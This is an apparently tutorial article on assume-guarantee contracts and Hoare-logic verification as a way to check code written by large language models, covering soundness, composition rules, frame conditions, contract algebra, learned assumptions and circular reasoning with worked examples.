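# Assume-guarantee contracts for checking LLM-written code, in formal logic and in natural language

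## What a contract is and what soundness promises

An assume-guarantee contract states what a piece of code may assume when it runs and what it must then deliver. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that the code meets its contract. If every piece of a large program has such a proof, and the contracts fit together, nobody has to examine the whole program at once. Computer scientists worked out the basic idea in the late 1960s, and engineers have used it mostly for software that must not fail. It now matters for ordinary software too, because large language models (LLMs), the AI systems that generate text and code, write code faster than people can read it.

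Company data show the shortage of readers. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) counted 105.9% more significant lines of code per human-landed change than a year earlier and 51% more changes per developer, and attributed over 80% of the growth to AI agents. Over the same period, the share of changes that got a code review (a colleague's reading before the change goes in) within 24 hours fell. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. They found that agents made coding more productive, but that part of the gain was slowed by review, which took longer and required revisions to more changes.

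Reviewers report the same thing. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those who answered the question, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews than before AI-assisted coding, and 22% found it easier. 40% had seen an increase in subtly incorrect code, and 26% had seen a decrease. Such code can pass its tests. One developer described an AI-written change that fixed one bug in a mail program but introduced another in the way people view their mail. The team noticed the new bug only after the change had been merged.

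An obvious remedy is to have AI read the code too. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% said that their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). A vendor of AI code review paid for the survey. It is unclear whether this helps with the backlog, since Newman and colleagues found no link between using AI for review and having less trouble keeping up. Meta's automated system, which combines a risk score with an LLM reviewer, had landed more than 331,000 changes, and developers later reverted these at a third of the rate of other changes. But the system accepts only changes that already look low-risk, so the comparison is biased in its favour. A filter like this can at best lower the rate of errors, without giving assurance about any particular change.

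Tests have a similar limit. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) describes how a programmer tries a program on particular cases and, once a reasonable variety of them has worked, believes that it will always work. But a function of two 64-bit integers has 2^128 possible inputs, and a test suite can cover only a tiny fraction of them. The remaining doubt also grows with the size of the program. *AI for software engineering* (Meyer, 2025) repeats a calculation by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra about a program of N modules, where a module is a unit of code that can be checked on its own, usually a function or a component. If each module is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the whole program is correct with probability p^N. At p = 99.9%, a program of a thousand modules has a 37% chance of being entirely correct, and one of five thousand has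 less than a 1% chance. Real modules are not independent, and mistakes that cluster together would raise those figures, but making each part very probably correct is not enough to make a large program reliable.

### Preconditions, postconditions and the Hoare triple

A specification describes what a program should do. To prove anything about a program, we need a specification with one fixed meaning. The standard form comes from Hoare's 1969 paper, which built on Robert Floyd's work on flowcharts. It is now written {P} C {Q} and called a Hoare triple. C is the code. The precondition P is a claim about the values of the variables before the code runs, and the postcondition Q is a claim about their values afterwards. The triple is true if, whenever P holds at the start and C finishes, Q holds at the end.

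The lecture notes in UT Austin's *Axiomatic Semantics and Hoare Logic* include both of these small cases:

- True: {x ≥ 5} x := x + 5 {x ≥ 10}
- False: {x = 0 or x = 1} x := x + 1 {x = 2}

The false triple fails because a run that starts with x = 0 ends with x = 1. A tester who tried only x = 1 would get 2 and see nothing wrong. Narrowing the precondition to x = 1 would make the triple true without changing the code, and so would loosening the postcondition to "x = 1 or x = 2". Both changes are logically valid, so the right choice depends on what the code was meant to do.

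Because of the words "and C finishes", a triple covers only runs that end, so it can be true even if C runs forever. Hoare worked through a program that divides x by y, both non-negative whole numbers, by repeated subtraction. It starts with remainder r = x and quotient q = 0, and as long as y ≤ r it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. He proved, with no precondition, that when the program ends, r < y and x = r + y × q. If y is 0, the loop runs forever because r never shrinks, but the triple is still true. A triple like this states only partial correctness. Total correctness also requires the program to end, so this program needs the precondition y > 0.

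A precondition and a postcondition together form a contract in the sense used here, with the precondition as its assumption and the postcondition as its guarantee. The word "contract" comes from Bertrand Meyer's method, Design by Contract. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, compared a function to a courier who must deliver within four hours, but only if the customer has paid and the parcel weighs no more than 5 kg. Under such a contract, a violated precondition is a bug in the calling code, and a violated postcondition is a bug in the function.

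### What a verifier does

A verifier such as Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool, checks code without running it. It turns the code and its contract into logical formulas and has another program, a solver, prove them.

For the true triple above, the verifier starts from the postcondition, x ≥ 10, and works backwards through the code to the weakest condition that guarantees it. For an assignment, this means substituting x + 5 for x, which gives x + 5 ≥ 10. The precondition must imply this condition, and the formula stating that, "x ≥ 5 implies x + 5 ≥ 10", is the verification condition. The solver (usually an SMT solver, which handles logic mixed with arithmetic and similar theories) then looks for a value of x that makes the formula false. If it can show that no such value exists, the triple is proved for every x without anyone testing individual values. For the false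 triple, the formula is "x = 0 or x = 1 implies x + 1 = 2", which is false when x = 0.

Loops are harder because the verifier can't determine in advance how many times a loop will run. Someone has to supply a loop invariant, a claim that holds when the program reaches the loop and still holds after every pass. The UT Austin notes give the example of a loop that adds 1 to x and subtracts 1 from y until y is 0. The precondition is x + y = n and the postcondition is x = n. The invariant x + y = n is enough to prove the postcondition, because each pass leaves the sum unchanged and the sum is just x once y is 0. If the invariant is correct but too weak, such as "true", the verifier can establish only that y = 0 at the end. It can't derive x = n, so it rejects a correct program. *Reasoning about Programs* (Torlak, 2014) gives weak invariants as one reason why verifiers raise false alarms.

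### Soundness and completeness

A checking method is sound if every claim it accepts is true, given the method's stated assumptions. It is complete if it accepts every true claim. Meyer, in *Soundness and Completeness*, defines the same terms by errors. A sound analysis reports every error, and a complete one reports only real errors.

An unsound method can pass faulty code, while an incomplete one can reject correct code or give up on it. When a verifier wrongly rejects a program, the programmer at least knows that something needs attention and can strengthen an invariant or simplify the code, though this takes time. When a verifier wrongly accepts a program, nobody has a reason to look again. Test suites are unsound by this definition, since faulty code can pass them, and so are reviews by people or LLMs. Passing them is still useful evidence about the code, but it is not a proof.

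Rice's theorem rules out an automatic method that is both sound and complete for any non-trivial question about what programs do. Achieving only one of the two is easy. For example, a verifier that rejects every program is sound, because it never misses an error. Meyer argues that soundness should take priority when the two conflict, because a missed error does more damage than a false alarm. He also warns that users abandon a tool that raises too many false alarms, so incompleteness can also lead to missed errors.

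Soundness can itself be proved. For Hoare's rules, the theorem is that every triple one can derive from them is true. *Module HoareLogic* contains a proof of this for a small programming language, checked by the proof assistant Coq, and a proof that a generator of verification conditions is sound. It also contains a completeness theorem, which states that the rules are enough to derive every true triple if one can settle all the logical implications that come up on the way. This is consistent with Rice's theorem because no solver can settle all such implications in general.

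Soundness also depends on the method's stated assumptions. Hoare listed several ways a computer might handle a number too large for it. One is to wrap around to zero and continue from there. On a machine that stores x in eight bits and wraps around, x = 253 satisfies the precondition x ≥ 5, but x + 5 comes out as 2. The triple given above as a true example is therefore false on that machine. The proof contains no mistake, but it is about ideal whole numbers. The trusted base is everything a proof relies on without proving it, including the model of the machine, the compiler and the verifier itself.

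### From intent to a working whole

Suppose a shop owner asks an LLM for a program that shows each product's average star rating, rounded to the nearest whole star. The LLM writes a division module with Hoare's postcondition and the assumption y > 0. It also writes an averaging module that calls the division module with the total number of stars as x and the number of ratings as y. Three links must hold for the owner to get the program they wanted.

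The division module satisfies its contract if it returns the right quotient and remainder for every x and every positive y, and a verifier can prove that it does.

One module's contract is linked to the next by what the modules assume about each other. The division module assumes that y is not 0, so the averaging module must never pass on a product without ratings. A verifier can prove this too, or reject the call if the averaging code overlooks the case, without looking inside the division module. Hoare pointed out that the proof of a subroutine can serve as a lemma in the proof of any program that calls it, and that one can replace the subroutine with another that meets the same criterion. Assume-guarantee contracts are valuable for large programs because the composition rule combines such local proofs into a proof of the whole.

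The remaining link is from intent to contract. Intent means what the owner wants the code to do, whether stated or not. Suppose a product has five ratings that add up to 19. The average is 3.8, and the owner expects to see four stars. If the contract for the whole program requires only the integer quotient, the program shows three stars and every proof succeeds. The verifier compares code with contracts and contracts with one another, but it has no access to the owner's intent. Hoare was careful to say that his techniques can prove a program correct if its user's intentions "can be described rigorously" as claims about the values of variables.

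That condition is hard to meet. Meyer points out that saying what one wants from a program is requirements engineering, among the hardest parts of software development, and that loose requirements used to be good enough because human programmers filled the gaps with common sense. An LLM can help write the contract, but he notes that it may then hallucinate in the specification as well as in the code. The proof will still succeed if the contract is vacuous and requires nothing of substance, or if it is misled and describes what the faulty code does instead of what the owner asked for.

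One could instead write the contract in plain English, which the owner can at least read and object to. But English has no single fixed meaning for a solver to work with, so a person or an LLM has to judge whether the code meets the contract and whether the contracts fit together. No soundness theorem covers that judgement.

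## Composing modules with the assume-guarantee rule

For formal contracts there is a soundness theorem, and its proof takes only a few lines. It concerns two modules, M1 and M2, and two claims, A and G:

- Premise 1: M1 always delivers A.
- Premise 2: M2 delivers G whenever A holds.
- Conclusion: M1 and M2 together deliver G.

Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008), in *Learning to divide and conquer*, write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ for the claim that every system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies G. In this notation the premises are ⟨true⟩ M1 ⟨A⟩ and ⟨A⟩ M2 ⟨G⟩, where "true" stands for no assumption at all. (Their paper numbers the modules the other way round.)

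To see why the rule is sound, suppose that both premises hold. M1 guarantees A in any environment, so A still holds when M1 runs alongside M2. The combined system contains M2 and satisfies A, so by premise 2 it also satisfies G. Both premises are needed, because premise 1 establishes only A, and without it we would know only that G holds if A does.

A is an interior contract that does not appear in the conclusion, so nobody has to trust the person or LLM that wrote it. If A is too strong, M1 fails premise 1, and if it is too weak, M2 fails premise 2. Either way the proof fails, so a bad A can't cause a false acceptance. The rule gives no such protection against a bad G, because the user relies on G directly.

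The rule is also complete, meaning that whenever M1 and M2 together satisfy G, some A makes both premises true. Păsăreanu and colleagues show this by letting A be a full description of M1. This saves no work, because checking M2 under that assumption amounts to checking the whole program. A useful assumption leaves out most of what M1 does and keeps only what M2 needs.

The rule can be applied repeatedly to longer chains. M1 guarantees A1, M2 guarantees A2 given A1, and M3 guarantees G given A2. Each proof involves one module and the claims on either side of it. Dijkstra's calculation doesn't apply here, because the proofs leave no separate doubt about each module to multiply. The remaining doubt is about the trusted base, which all the proofs share. But the first module must not depend on later ones, and modules that depend on each other require a different rule.

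### Function calls

In ordinary programs, modules interact mostly through function calls. When the verifier checks a caller, it must prove before each call that the function's precondition holds for the arguments being passed. It can then assume the postcondition after the call, without looking at the function's body. It proves separately, and only once, that the body meets the contract, however many callers there are.

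The caller has to prove that the precondition holds before the call, without using the postcondition of that call. The reasoning is therefore not circular, even though the function relies on the caller for its precondition and the caller relies on the function for its postcondition.

*PolyVer* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses contracts in this way to verify programs that mix C and Rust. One verifier checks the C functions and another checks the Rust functions, and contracts in a small common language connect the two. Where one function runs after another, the interface check requires the earlier function's postcondition to imply the later one's precondition for all values of the variables. The tool then replaces every function with its contract and checks the program as a whole. If a property holds for this simplified program, it holds for the real one, because a valid contract allows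 everything the function can do. This theorem assumes that the verifiers are sound and that every function terminates.

The converse is false because a contract usually allows behavior that the function never produces, so the simplified program can violate a property that the real program satisfies. Chen and colleagues therefore test each violation against the real program before reporting it as a bug.

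### A worked example

Suppose a shop keeps its product numbers in a sorted list a and its prices in a second list p, in the same order. With a = [3, 5, 9] and p = [10, 20, 30], product 5 costs 20. An LLM writes one function that finds the position of a product and another that looks up the price at a position:

```
find(a, k) returns r
  requires  a is sorted
  ensures   (0 ≤ r < |a| and a[r] = k)
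            or (r = -1 and k is not in a)

price(p, i) returns v
  requires  0 ≤ i < |p|
  ensures   v = p[i]
```

Here |a| is the length of a, and positions count from 0. The LLM then composes the two functions as price(p, find(a, k)).

The verifier starts with the inner call. The precondition of find holds because 3 ≤ 5 ≤ 9. After the call, the verifier knows the postcondition of find and nothing else about r. It must now prove the precondition of price, which is 0 ≤ r < 3. The interface check is the formula

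((0 ≤ r < 3 and a[r] = k) or (r = −1 and k is not in a)) implies 0 ≤ r < 3.

The solver looks for values that make the formula false and finds k = 4 with r = −1. The left side is true because 4 is not in the list, and the right side is false, so the verifier rejects the composition.

Neither function has a bug. A tester who tried products 3, 5 and 9 would get 10, 20 and 30, all correct. In Python, position −1 means the last item of a list, so for k = 4, a product that doesn't exist, the program would return a price of 30 instead of crashing.

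The repair is a guard between the two calls:

```
r := find(a, k)
if r ≠ -1 then return price(p, r)
else return "no such product"
```

At the call to price, the verifier now also knows that r ≠ −1, so the interface check becomes

If ((0 ≤ r < 3 and a[r] = k) or (r = −1 and k is not in a)) and r ≠ −1, then 0 ≤ r < 3.

If find returned a position, then 0 ≤ r < 3. If find returned −1, the guard is false and the program never reaches the call. The formula therefore holds for every k, including untested product numbers.

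If the program has to work for any two lists, the check fails again. The contract of find guarantees r < |a|, but price requires r < |p|. With p = [10, 20] and k = 9, find returns 2, and p has no position 2. The program therefore needs its own precondition, |a| ≤ |p|, which its callers must prove. The interface check exposes this unwritten assumption, but it can't expose all of them. The shop also relies on the two lists being in the same order, and no proof fails if they aren't, because neither contract includes this condition.

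### Frame conditions

The successful proof relied on a and p being the same before and after the call to find, but neither contract includes this requirement. A frame condition would add it by listing what the module may change and requiring everything not on that list to stay the same. Frame conditions often also list what a module may read.

Suppose an LLM rewrites find to move each product it finds to the front of the list, a common trick for speeding up repeated searches. For k = 5, the new version turns a into [5, 3, 9] and returns 0. Its postcondition holds, since a[0] = 5. The index 0 passes the guard and is a valid position in p, so price returns 10, which is wrong because product 5 costs 20. Both functions have still met their written contracts. The next search also starts from an unsorted list, which violates the precondition of find.

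Whether a verifier accepts this program depends on how it treats variables that the contract doesn't mention. A verifier that assumes the call leaves them unchanged, without checking the function's code, accepts the program and is therefore unsound. Dafny requires each method to list the existing objects it may change and checks the code against that list, so the new find would itself fail verification. Frama-C, a verifier for C, assumes that a function without such a list may change anything. This is also sound, but the verifier then has no information about p after the call, so it can't prove even the correct program.

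Chen and colleagues give an example of such a false alarm. In a subway control system, a train repeatedly requests permission to pass. A C function answers at random if the request number is below 3 and grants permission otherwise. An LLM proposed the contract "the request number is below 3, or the answer is yes", and the C verifier proved it. But the model checker (a program that explores every state a system can reach) found a run in which the request number jumped from 2 to 10 during the call. The function never changes that number, but the contract allowed it to. After the verifier confirmed that the jump was impossible, the LLM added a clause requiring the request number to be the same before and after the call. The tool's prompt now includes an instruction to identify variables that a function leaves unchanged.

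Limits on reading help in a similar way. Suppose a function `total(p)` adds up the prices. If `total` may read only `p`, a change to `a` cannot affect its result, and the verifier can prove this without using the body of `total`.

Frame conditions justify the step in the basic rule where M1 still delivers A when M2 runs alongside it. That step fails if M2 can overwrite the data that A describes. The problem is more serious when programs run at the same time, because one can change a shared variable while the other is halfway through its work. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018) note in *Contracts for System Design* that preconditions and postconditions suit programs that do one thing at a time. For concurrent programs, researchers added "rely" conditions, which limit how a module's surroundings may interfere during a run, and matching guarantees about the module's own interference.

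### The algebra of contracts

Car and aircraft makers assemble parts from many suppliers, and *Contracts for System Design* was written with them in mind. It treats contracts as mathematical objects that can be compared and combined before any part exists. In *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023) restate the earlier paper's main formulas in terms of sets.

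The elements of these sets are behaviours. A behaviour is a complete record of one possible run, such as the values of k, r and v in the price lookup. An assumption A is the set of behaviours in which the assumption holds, and a guarantee G is likewise a set. A module M is the set of all behaviours that it can produce or take part in. It satisfies the contract (A, G) if

M ∩ A ⊆ G.

In words, whenever M runs and the assumption holds, the guarantee holds too. *Compositional Contract Abstraction for System Design* (Benveniste, Nickovic and Henzinger, 2014) also writes this as M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is the set of behaviours outside A. The second form shows that the contract permits any behaviour once the assumption fails. For example, price may return any value for position −1.

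Replacing G with G ∪ ¬A writes this permission into the guarantee and produces a saturated contract. Exactly the same modules satisfy it, but the formulas for comparing and combining contracts become simpler.

A contract (A′, G′) refines a contract (A, G), both saturated, if

A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G.

The refined contract has a weaker assumption, so it accepts every situation the old one accepted and perhaps more. Its guarantee is stronger, so it allows no outcome the old one ruled out. Any module that satisfies the refined contract can replace one that satisfied the old contract. For instance, a version of find that also works on unsorted lists and always returns the first match refines the original contract. A version that requires k to be in the list does not refine it, even though it never returns −1, because existing callers may pass a product number that isn't in the list.

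The composition of two saturated contracts (A1, G1) and (A2, G2) has

- guarantee G1 ∩ G2,
- assumption (A1 ∩ A2) ∪ ¬(G1 ∩ G2).

The composed guarantee is that both modules keep their guarantees. The surroundings don't have to ensure all of A1 and A2, because each module can help to meet the other's assumption. Benveniste and colleagues therefore define the composed assumption as the largest set A such that A together with G2 implies A1, and A together with G1 implies A2. For saturated contracts, this gives the formula above. The term ¬(G1 ∩ G2) covers behaviours that the modules themselves rule out, so the surroundings don't have to prevent them.

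The unguarded call price(p, find(a, k)) illustrates the formula. With a = [3, 5, 9] and p = [10, 20, 30] fixed, A1 always holds because a is sorted, and G1 is the postcondition of find. A2 is 0 ≤ r < 3, and the saturated G2 is "v = p[r], or r is out of range". The surroundings control k but not r or v, so they may supply a given k only if every behaviour with that k lies in the composed assumption.

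When k = 5, every behaviour is in the composed assumption. If r is in range, the behaviour lies in A1 ∩ A2. If r is out of range, the behaviour violates G1, because find must return a position when the product exists, so it lies in ¬(G1 ∩ G2). When k = 4, the behaviour with r = −1 satisfies G1, and it satisfies G2 because r is out of range, but it violates A2. It is therefore outside the composed assumption, so the surroundings must not supply 4. The formula gives the precondition that the unguarded program needs, which is that k is 3, 5 or 9.

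This result would be unsound without saturation. If G2 were just "r is in range and v = p[r]", no behaviour with k = 4 could satisfy both guarantees, so all such behaviours would be in ¬(G1 ∩ G2) and the composed assumption would admit k = 4. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) uses formulas that include the saturation step, so they also work for contracts that haven't been saturated.

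Before anyone writes code, a designer can check that the composition of all the interior contracts refines the top-level contract. Teams or LLM sessions can then implement the modules independently. Benveniste and colleagues prove that if each of two compatible contracts is replaced by a refinement, the new composition refines the old one. If an LLM later rewrites `find`, the verifier has to check the new code against `find`'s contract but doesn't have to repeat the callers' proofs.

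Incer and colleagues also describe the quotient, an operation that computes the contract of a missing module. If the top-level contract is (A, G) and an existing module has contract (A′, G′), the missing module may assume A and G′. It must guarantee both G and A′, because the existing module assumes A′. The quotient could give an LLM an exact specification for the missing module.

*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka, 2026) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the local contracts in a network of controllers to ensure the global one. Each controller's guarantee must imply what its neighbours assume about it, and the dependencies must not form a cycle. In this setting, checking guarantees against assumptions is therefore not enough when modules rely on each other.

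### Computing assumptions instead of writing them

Finding a good assumption by hand is difficult, which Păsăreanu and colleagues say has limited the practical use of assume-guarantee reasoning. Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu automated this step in *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification* (2003), which grew out of a NASA project on software for autonomous missions. They describe modules as state machines that exchange signals and verify them with a model checker. Checking modules separately can save a great deal of memory, because the number of states can multiply when modules run together.

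Their small example is a communication channel with two modules. The Input module receives data (the signal "input"), passes it on ("send") and waits for an acknowledgement ("ack"). The Output module takes the data, delivers it ("output") and sends the acknowledgement. Inputs and outputs should alternate, starting with an input. Input can't ensure this alone, so it needs an assumption about Output.

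A learning algorithm called L* builds the assumption as a small state machine. It proposes sequences of signals, and the model checker determines whether each one could lead Input to violate the property. When L* has enough answers to form a candidate assumption A, the method tests both premises of the basic rule:

1. Does Input deliver the property whenever A holds? If not, A is too weak, and L* uses the failing run to strengthen it.
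2. Does Output always deliver A? If so, the proof is complete. If not, the method replays Output's failing run against Input. If the property fails, the program has a real bug. If the property survives, A is too strong, and L* must weaken it to admit that run.

In the channel example, the first candidate was too weak because it allowed the run *input, send, ack, input*, in which the acknowledgement arrives before any output and Input accepts new data too early. The second candidate excluded this run and passed both tests. Cobleigh and colleagues then replaced Output with a version that can accept several sends before it produces an output. The second candidate was now too strong because it excluded the run *send, send, output*, which is harmless since Input never sends twice without an acknowledgement. Two candidates later, the method had an assumption that passed both tests.

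The procedure always terminates with the right answer for systems of this kind. In the worst case, L* learns the weakest assumption, which allows exactly the environments in which Input satisfies the property. If the smallest state machine for that assumption has n states, L* makes at most n − 1 wrong guesses.

Cobleigh and colleagues also tried the method on a design model of the control software for K9, an experimental Mars rover. They checked one property of two modules, and after trying four candidate assumptions, the method showed that the property was false. The largest check covered 464 states, compared with 3,630 for the two modules together, but the whole process took 8.6 seconds, compared with 0.5 for the direct check. Saving memory but taking longer is worthwhile mainly for systems too large to check directly. In later work, Păsăreanu and colleagues reduced the overhead by starting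 with assumptions about only a few of the signals that pass between modules and adding others when a proof needed them.

L* needs modules with finitely many states, so it can't produce a contract for a function such as find, which works on lists of any length. PolyVer keeps the cycle of guessing and checking but has an LLM make the guesses. The LLM reads a function and proposes a contract, a verifier checks the contract against the code, and the model checker tests whether all the contracts together prove the property of the whole program. When a check fails, the counterexample goes back to the LLM. For the subway function, the LLM first proposed that the function grants a request exactly when its number is at least 3. The verifier rejected this because the function can also grant request 1.

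With OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, the tool completed all 22 benchmark programs that Chen and colleagues took from earlier work. In 18 of them, the contracts needed no correction by the verifier. Each program has at most 64 lines of C, and Chen and colleagues call them "arguably toy examples". Conventional synthesis programs, which were given only examples of each function's inputs and outputs, failed to finish on most of them.

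PolyVer does not have to trust the LLM, because a verifier checks every contract the LLM proposes against the code. A false contract only leads to another round of guessing. This protection covers interior contracts only. A contract derived from faulty code can specify the faulty behavior, so the top-level contract has to come from a source other than the code.

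## When modules depend on each other

The basic rule needs a first module that delivers its guarantee in any environment, and many programs don't have one. A client waits for a server's replies while the server waits for the client's requests. In a calculator, the function that reads a sum calls the function that reads a product, which calls the first function again when it meets a bracket. For programs like these, one would want a circular rule:

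- Premise 1: M1 delivers B whenever A holds.
- Premise 2: M2 delivers A whenever B holds.
- Conclusion: M1 and M2 together deliver A and B.

When two modules each assume exactly what the other guarantees, every interface check succeeds, but concluding from this that both guarantees hold is unsound. "If A then B" and "if B then A" are both true when A and B are both false. Abadi and Plotkin (1993), in *A Logical View of Composition*, call the reasoning "obviously (and intriguingly) circular", though they add that it is sound for some properties under extra conditions.

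### Two processes that wait forever

Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, show the problem with two one-line processes, M1 and M2. The flags c and d both start at 0. M1 repeatedly copies d into c, and M2 repeatedly copies c into d.

Let A be "d eventually becomes 1" and B be "c eventually becomes 1". If d becomes 1 and stays there long enough for M1 to copy it, c becomes 1 too, so premise 1 holds. Premise 2 holds for the same reason. But each process only copies 0s, so both flags stay at 0 forever. A verifier that used the circular rule would accept a program that hangs.

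Now let A be "d is always 0" and B be "c is always 0". The premises hold again, and this time the conclusion does too. If the flags ever changed, one of them would have to change first, and the process that changed it would have broken its guarantee while its assumption still held. Neither process can do this, so neither flag changes.

The argument works only for safety properties, which informally mean that nothing bad happens and which can fail only at some particular instant. "c eventually becomes 1" is a liveness property, and it never fails at any particular moment, because however long c has been 0, it could still become 1 later. Abadi and Lamport call violations of liveness properties "sins of omission".

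### Closing the circle one step at a time

Even for safety properties, the contract has to mean more than a plain "if". Suppose that A and B are the same property and that M1 and M2 can do anything. Both premises then become "if A, then A", which is true, but the conclusion is false. *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* (Maier, 2003) uses this case to show that the rule needs a further condition.

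The usual repair is to count steps:

- M1: for every k, if A has held through step k, then B holds through step k + 1.
- M2: for every k, if B has held through step k, then A holds through step k + 1.

The proof is by induction. Neither assumption can have failed before the first step, so both guarantees hold at step 1. If both have held through step k, then M1 keeps B true and M2 keeps A true through step k + 1. Both therefore hold through every step, which for a safety property means they hold for the whole run.

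The one-step delay is essential. If M1 had to deliver B at step k + 1 only when A also held at step k + 1, A and B could both fail at that step without either module violating its contract. For eventual properties, the induction is valid but proves nothing useful, because it shows only that c could still become 1 after any finite number of steps, which is also true of the two waiting processes.

*Proofs of Networks of Processes* (Misra and Chandy, 1981) introduced this kind of contract for processes that communicate only by messages, so each step is a message. As Hannemann and Bredereke (2004) explain in *Assumption-Commitment-based Reasoning*, the guarantee must hold at the start, and after each message if the assumption held after all earlier ones. One of their examples is a process that receives two numbers and sends their sum, which is even as long as the numbers it receives are odd.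 Suppose a second process first sends it 1 and 1, and from then on adds 1 to each sum and sends the result back twice. The sums 2, 6, 14 and so on are even because the inputs are odd, and each input after the first two is odd because the previous sum is even. This circular reasoning is valid because the first two inputs are odd without any assumption.

Jones (1983), in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*, dealt with processes that share variables. He gave each process a rely-condition and a matching guarantee-condition. In his main example, several tasks search a list for the first item with some property. Take the prices [40, 25, 10, 15] and look for the first one under 20, counting positions from 0. One task checks the even positions and another the odd ones. They share a variable t, the lowest matching position so far, which starts at 4 to mean "none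 found". The contract is the same for both tasks:

- Rely: the prices don't change, and t never goes up.
- Guarantee: any change to t lowers it, to the position of a price under 20.

Each task needs the other never to raise t. Jones's interface check requires each task's guarantee to imply the other's rely-condition, which it does here. The designer can prove this before anyone writes the tasks. In the earlier method of Susan Owicki and David Gries, one proved the finished tasks separately, then checked that the proofs did not interfere with each other, so a wrong assumption could surface after all the work was done.

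The tasks must still meet their guarantees, which is difficult here because one task can change t between the other's read and write. Suppose the odd task finds 15 at position 3, reads t = 4 and prepares to lower t to 3. Before it writes, the even task finds 10 at position 2 and sets t to 2. The odd task then writes 3, and the program returns the wrong position. Tests could easily miss this error because it depends on timing. One of Jones's final programs avoids it by giving t its own task, which compares and updates the value without interruption. His method did not yet handle deadlock, in which processes wait for each other forever.

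Pnueli's *In Transition From Global to Modular Temporal Reasoning about Programs* (1985) brought these contracts into temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "eventually". According to Abadi and Lamport, his theorem supported circular reasoning between modules for safety properties, but for "eventually" properties he used plain implication, which doesn't support such reasoning.

Abadi and Lamport's Composition Theorem covers any number of modules and allows guarantees to require that something eventually happens. But each module's assumption must follow from the safety parts of the guarantees, together with whatever the whole system may assume about its surroundings. When they published the theorem, they had applied it only to toy examples.

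### Eventual properties that support each other

Some circular arguments about eventual properties are sound, and they arise in real hardware. McMillan (1999), in *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness*, studied a processor design in which instructions wait in slots for their inputs. He wanted to prove that the inputs of every waiting instruction eventually arrive, and that every waiting instruction eventually produces its result. Each claim depends on the other, because an instruction can't run without its inputs, and those inputs are the results of other instructions.

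He broke the circle using the time at which instructions enter the processor. An instruction that produces an input always enters at least one time unit before the instruction that needs it. So to prove that inputs arrive for instructions entering at time t, he only had to assume that instructions entering up to time t − 1 produce their results.

McMillan's rule requires every claim in the circle to have the form "at every time, p", where p may contain "eventually". Every circle must also include at least one link with the delay, where the proof at time t uses the other claim only up to t − 1. The two flags fail this test at time 0 because there is no earlier time to assume anything about. One would have to prove that c eventually becomes 1 without using the claim about the other flag.

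The processor proof also needed fairness constraints on the arbiters, the parts that decide which instruction goes next, because an arbiter could otherwise pass over the same instruction forever. With these constraints, a model checker took 3.2 seconds to prove both claims for any number of slots, registers and execution units. Rushby later used the PVS verification system to prove McMillan's rule sound (*Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, 2001).

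### Why sound circular rules reject some correct programs

The delay is a side condition, an extra requirement that keeps out unsound circles. Ideally it would keep out nothing else. Maier proved that no rule can achieve this if four conditions hold:

- **Setting.** Systems and properties belong to one partially ordered set with a greatest element, in which any two elements have a greatest lower bound, their "meet". The order stands for "satisfies" and the meet for running systems together or joining properties with "and". The set contains a fork of infinite width, meaning an infinite collection in which any two different members have the same meet, itself a member.
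- **Assume-guarantee form.** The conclusion concerns the two systems running together. None of the systems or properties on its assuming side appears among the things the premises guarantee.
- **Circular.** The premises alone don't imply the conclusion.
- **Compositional.** No premise mentions the two systems together. The side condition is built with "and", "or" and "not" from conditions that each involve at most one of the systems, along with any of the properties.

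No rule that meets these conditions is both sound and complete. "Complete" here means that the side condition holds whenever the premises and the conclusion are true. The fork condition is mild because sets of infinite runs and safety properties both satisfy it as long as two different events are possible.

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose the side condition amounts to r yes-or-no questions about the first system and some number about the second. There are at most 2^r patterns of answers about the first system, so among 2^r + 1 members of a fork, two must have the same pattern. Let the property to prove be the common meet. Any two different members satisfy it when they run together, but a member paired with a copy of itself does not, unless that member is the meet. Call the two members with the same pattern x and y, where x is not the meet. A sound and complete rule must accept y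 paired with x and reject x paired with x. But the answers are the same in both cases, so the rule cannot do both.

This doesn't endanger soundness, but some correct programs will need a different proof, which takes effort. One could use a side condition that examines both systems together, but that would lose much of the benefit of modules. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (Namjoshi and Trefler, 2000) gives a circular rule that is sound and complete in another sense. Whenever the conclusion is true, there are auxiliary claims about the system that make the premises provable. Someone has to find those claims, and Maier describes this as trading a simpler system for a harder search. An LLM could do some of the searching, as LLMs do for ordinary contracts in PolyVer.

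### Mutual recursion and "ensures false"

In ordinary code, circles arise when functions call each other. Consider this pair:

```
f(n) returns r
  ensures false
{ r := g(n) }

g(n) returns r
  ensures false
{ r := f(n) }
```

A verifier that ignores termination can accept two functions, f and g, that call each other and both have the postcondition "false", even though no state satisfies "false". To check f, the verifier assumes that g's postcondition holds after the call to g. That postcondition is "false", which is also what it has to prove for f, so f passes. It checks g the same way, using f's postcondition.

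Both contracts are true as statements of partial correctness, because neither function ever returns. Partial correctness is a safety property because it can fail only when a function returns a wrong result. The induction here is over nested calls. In any call that returns, the innermost calls make no further calls, so they meet their contracts without relying on any others, and the calls around them can then rely on those contracts. Calls to f and g never reach an innermost call, so the induction has no base case. Termination is a claim that something eventually happens, so it needs a separate proof.

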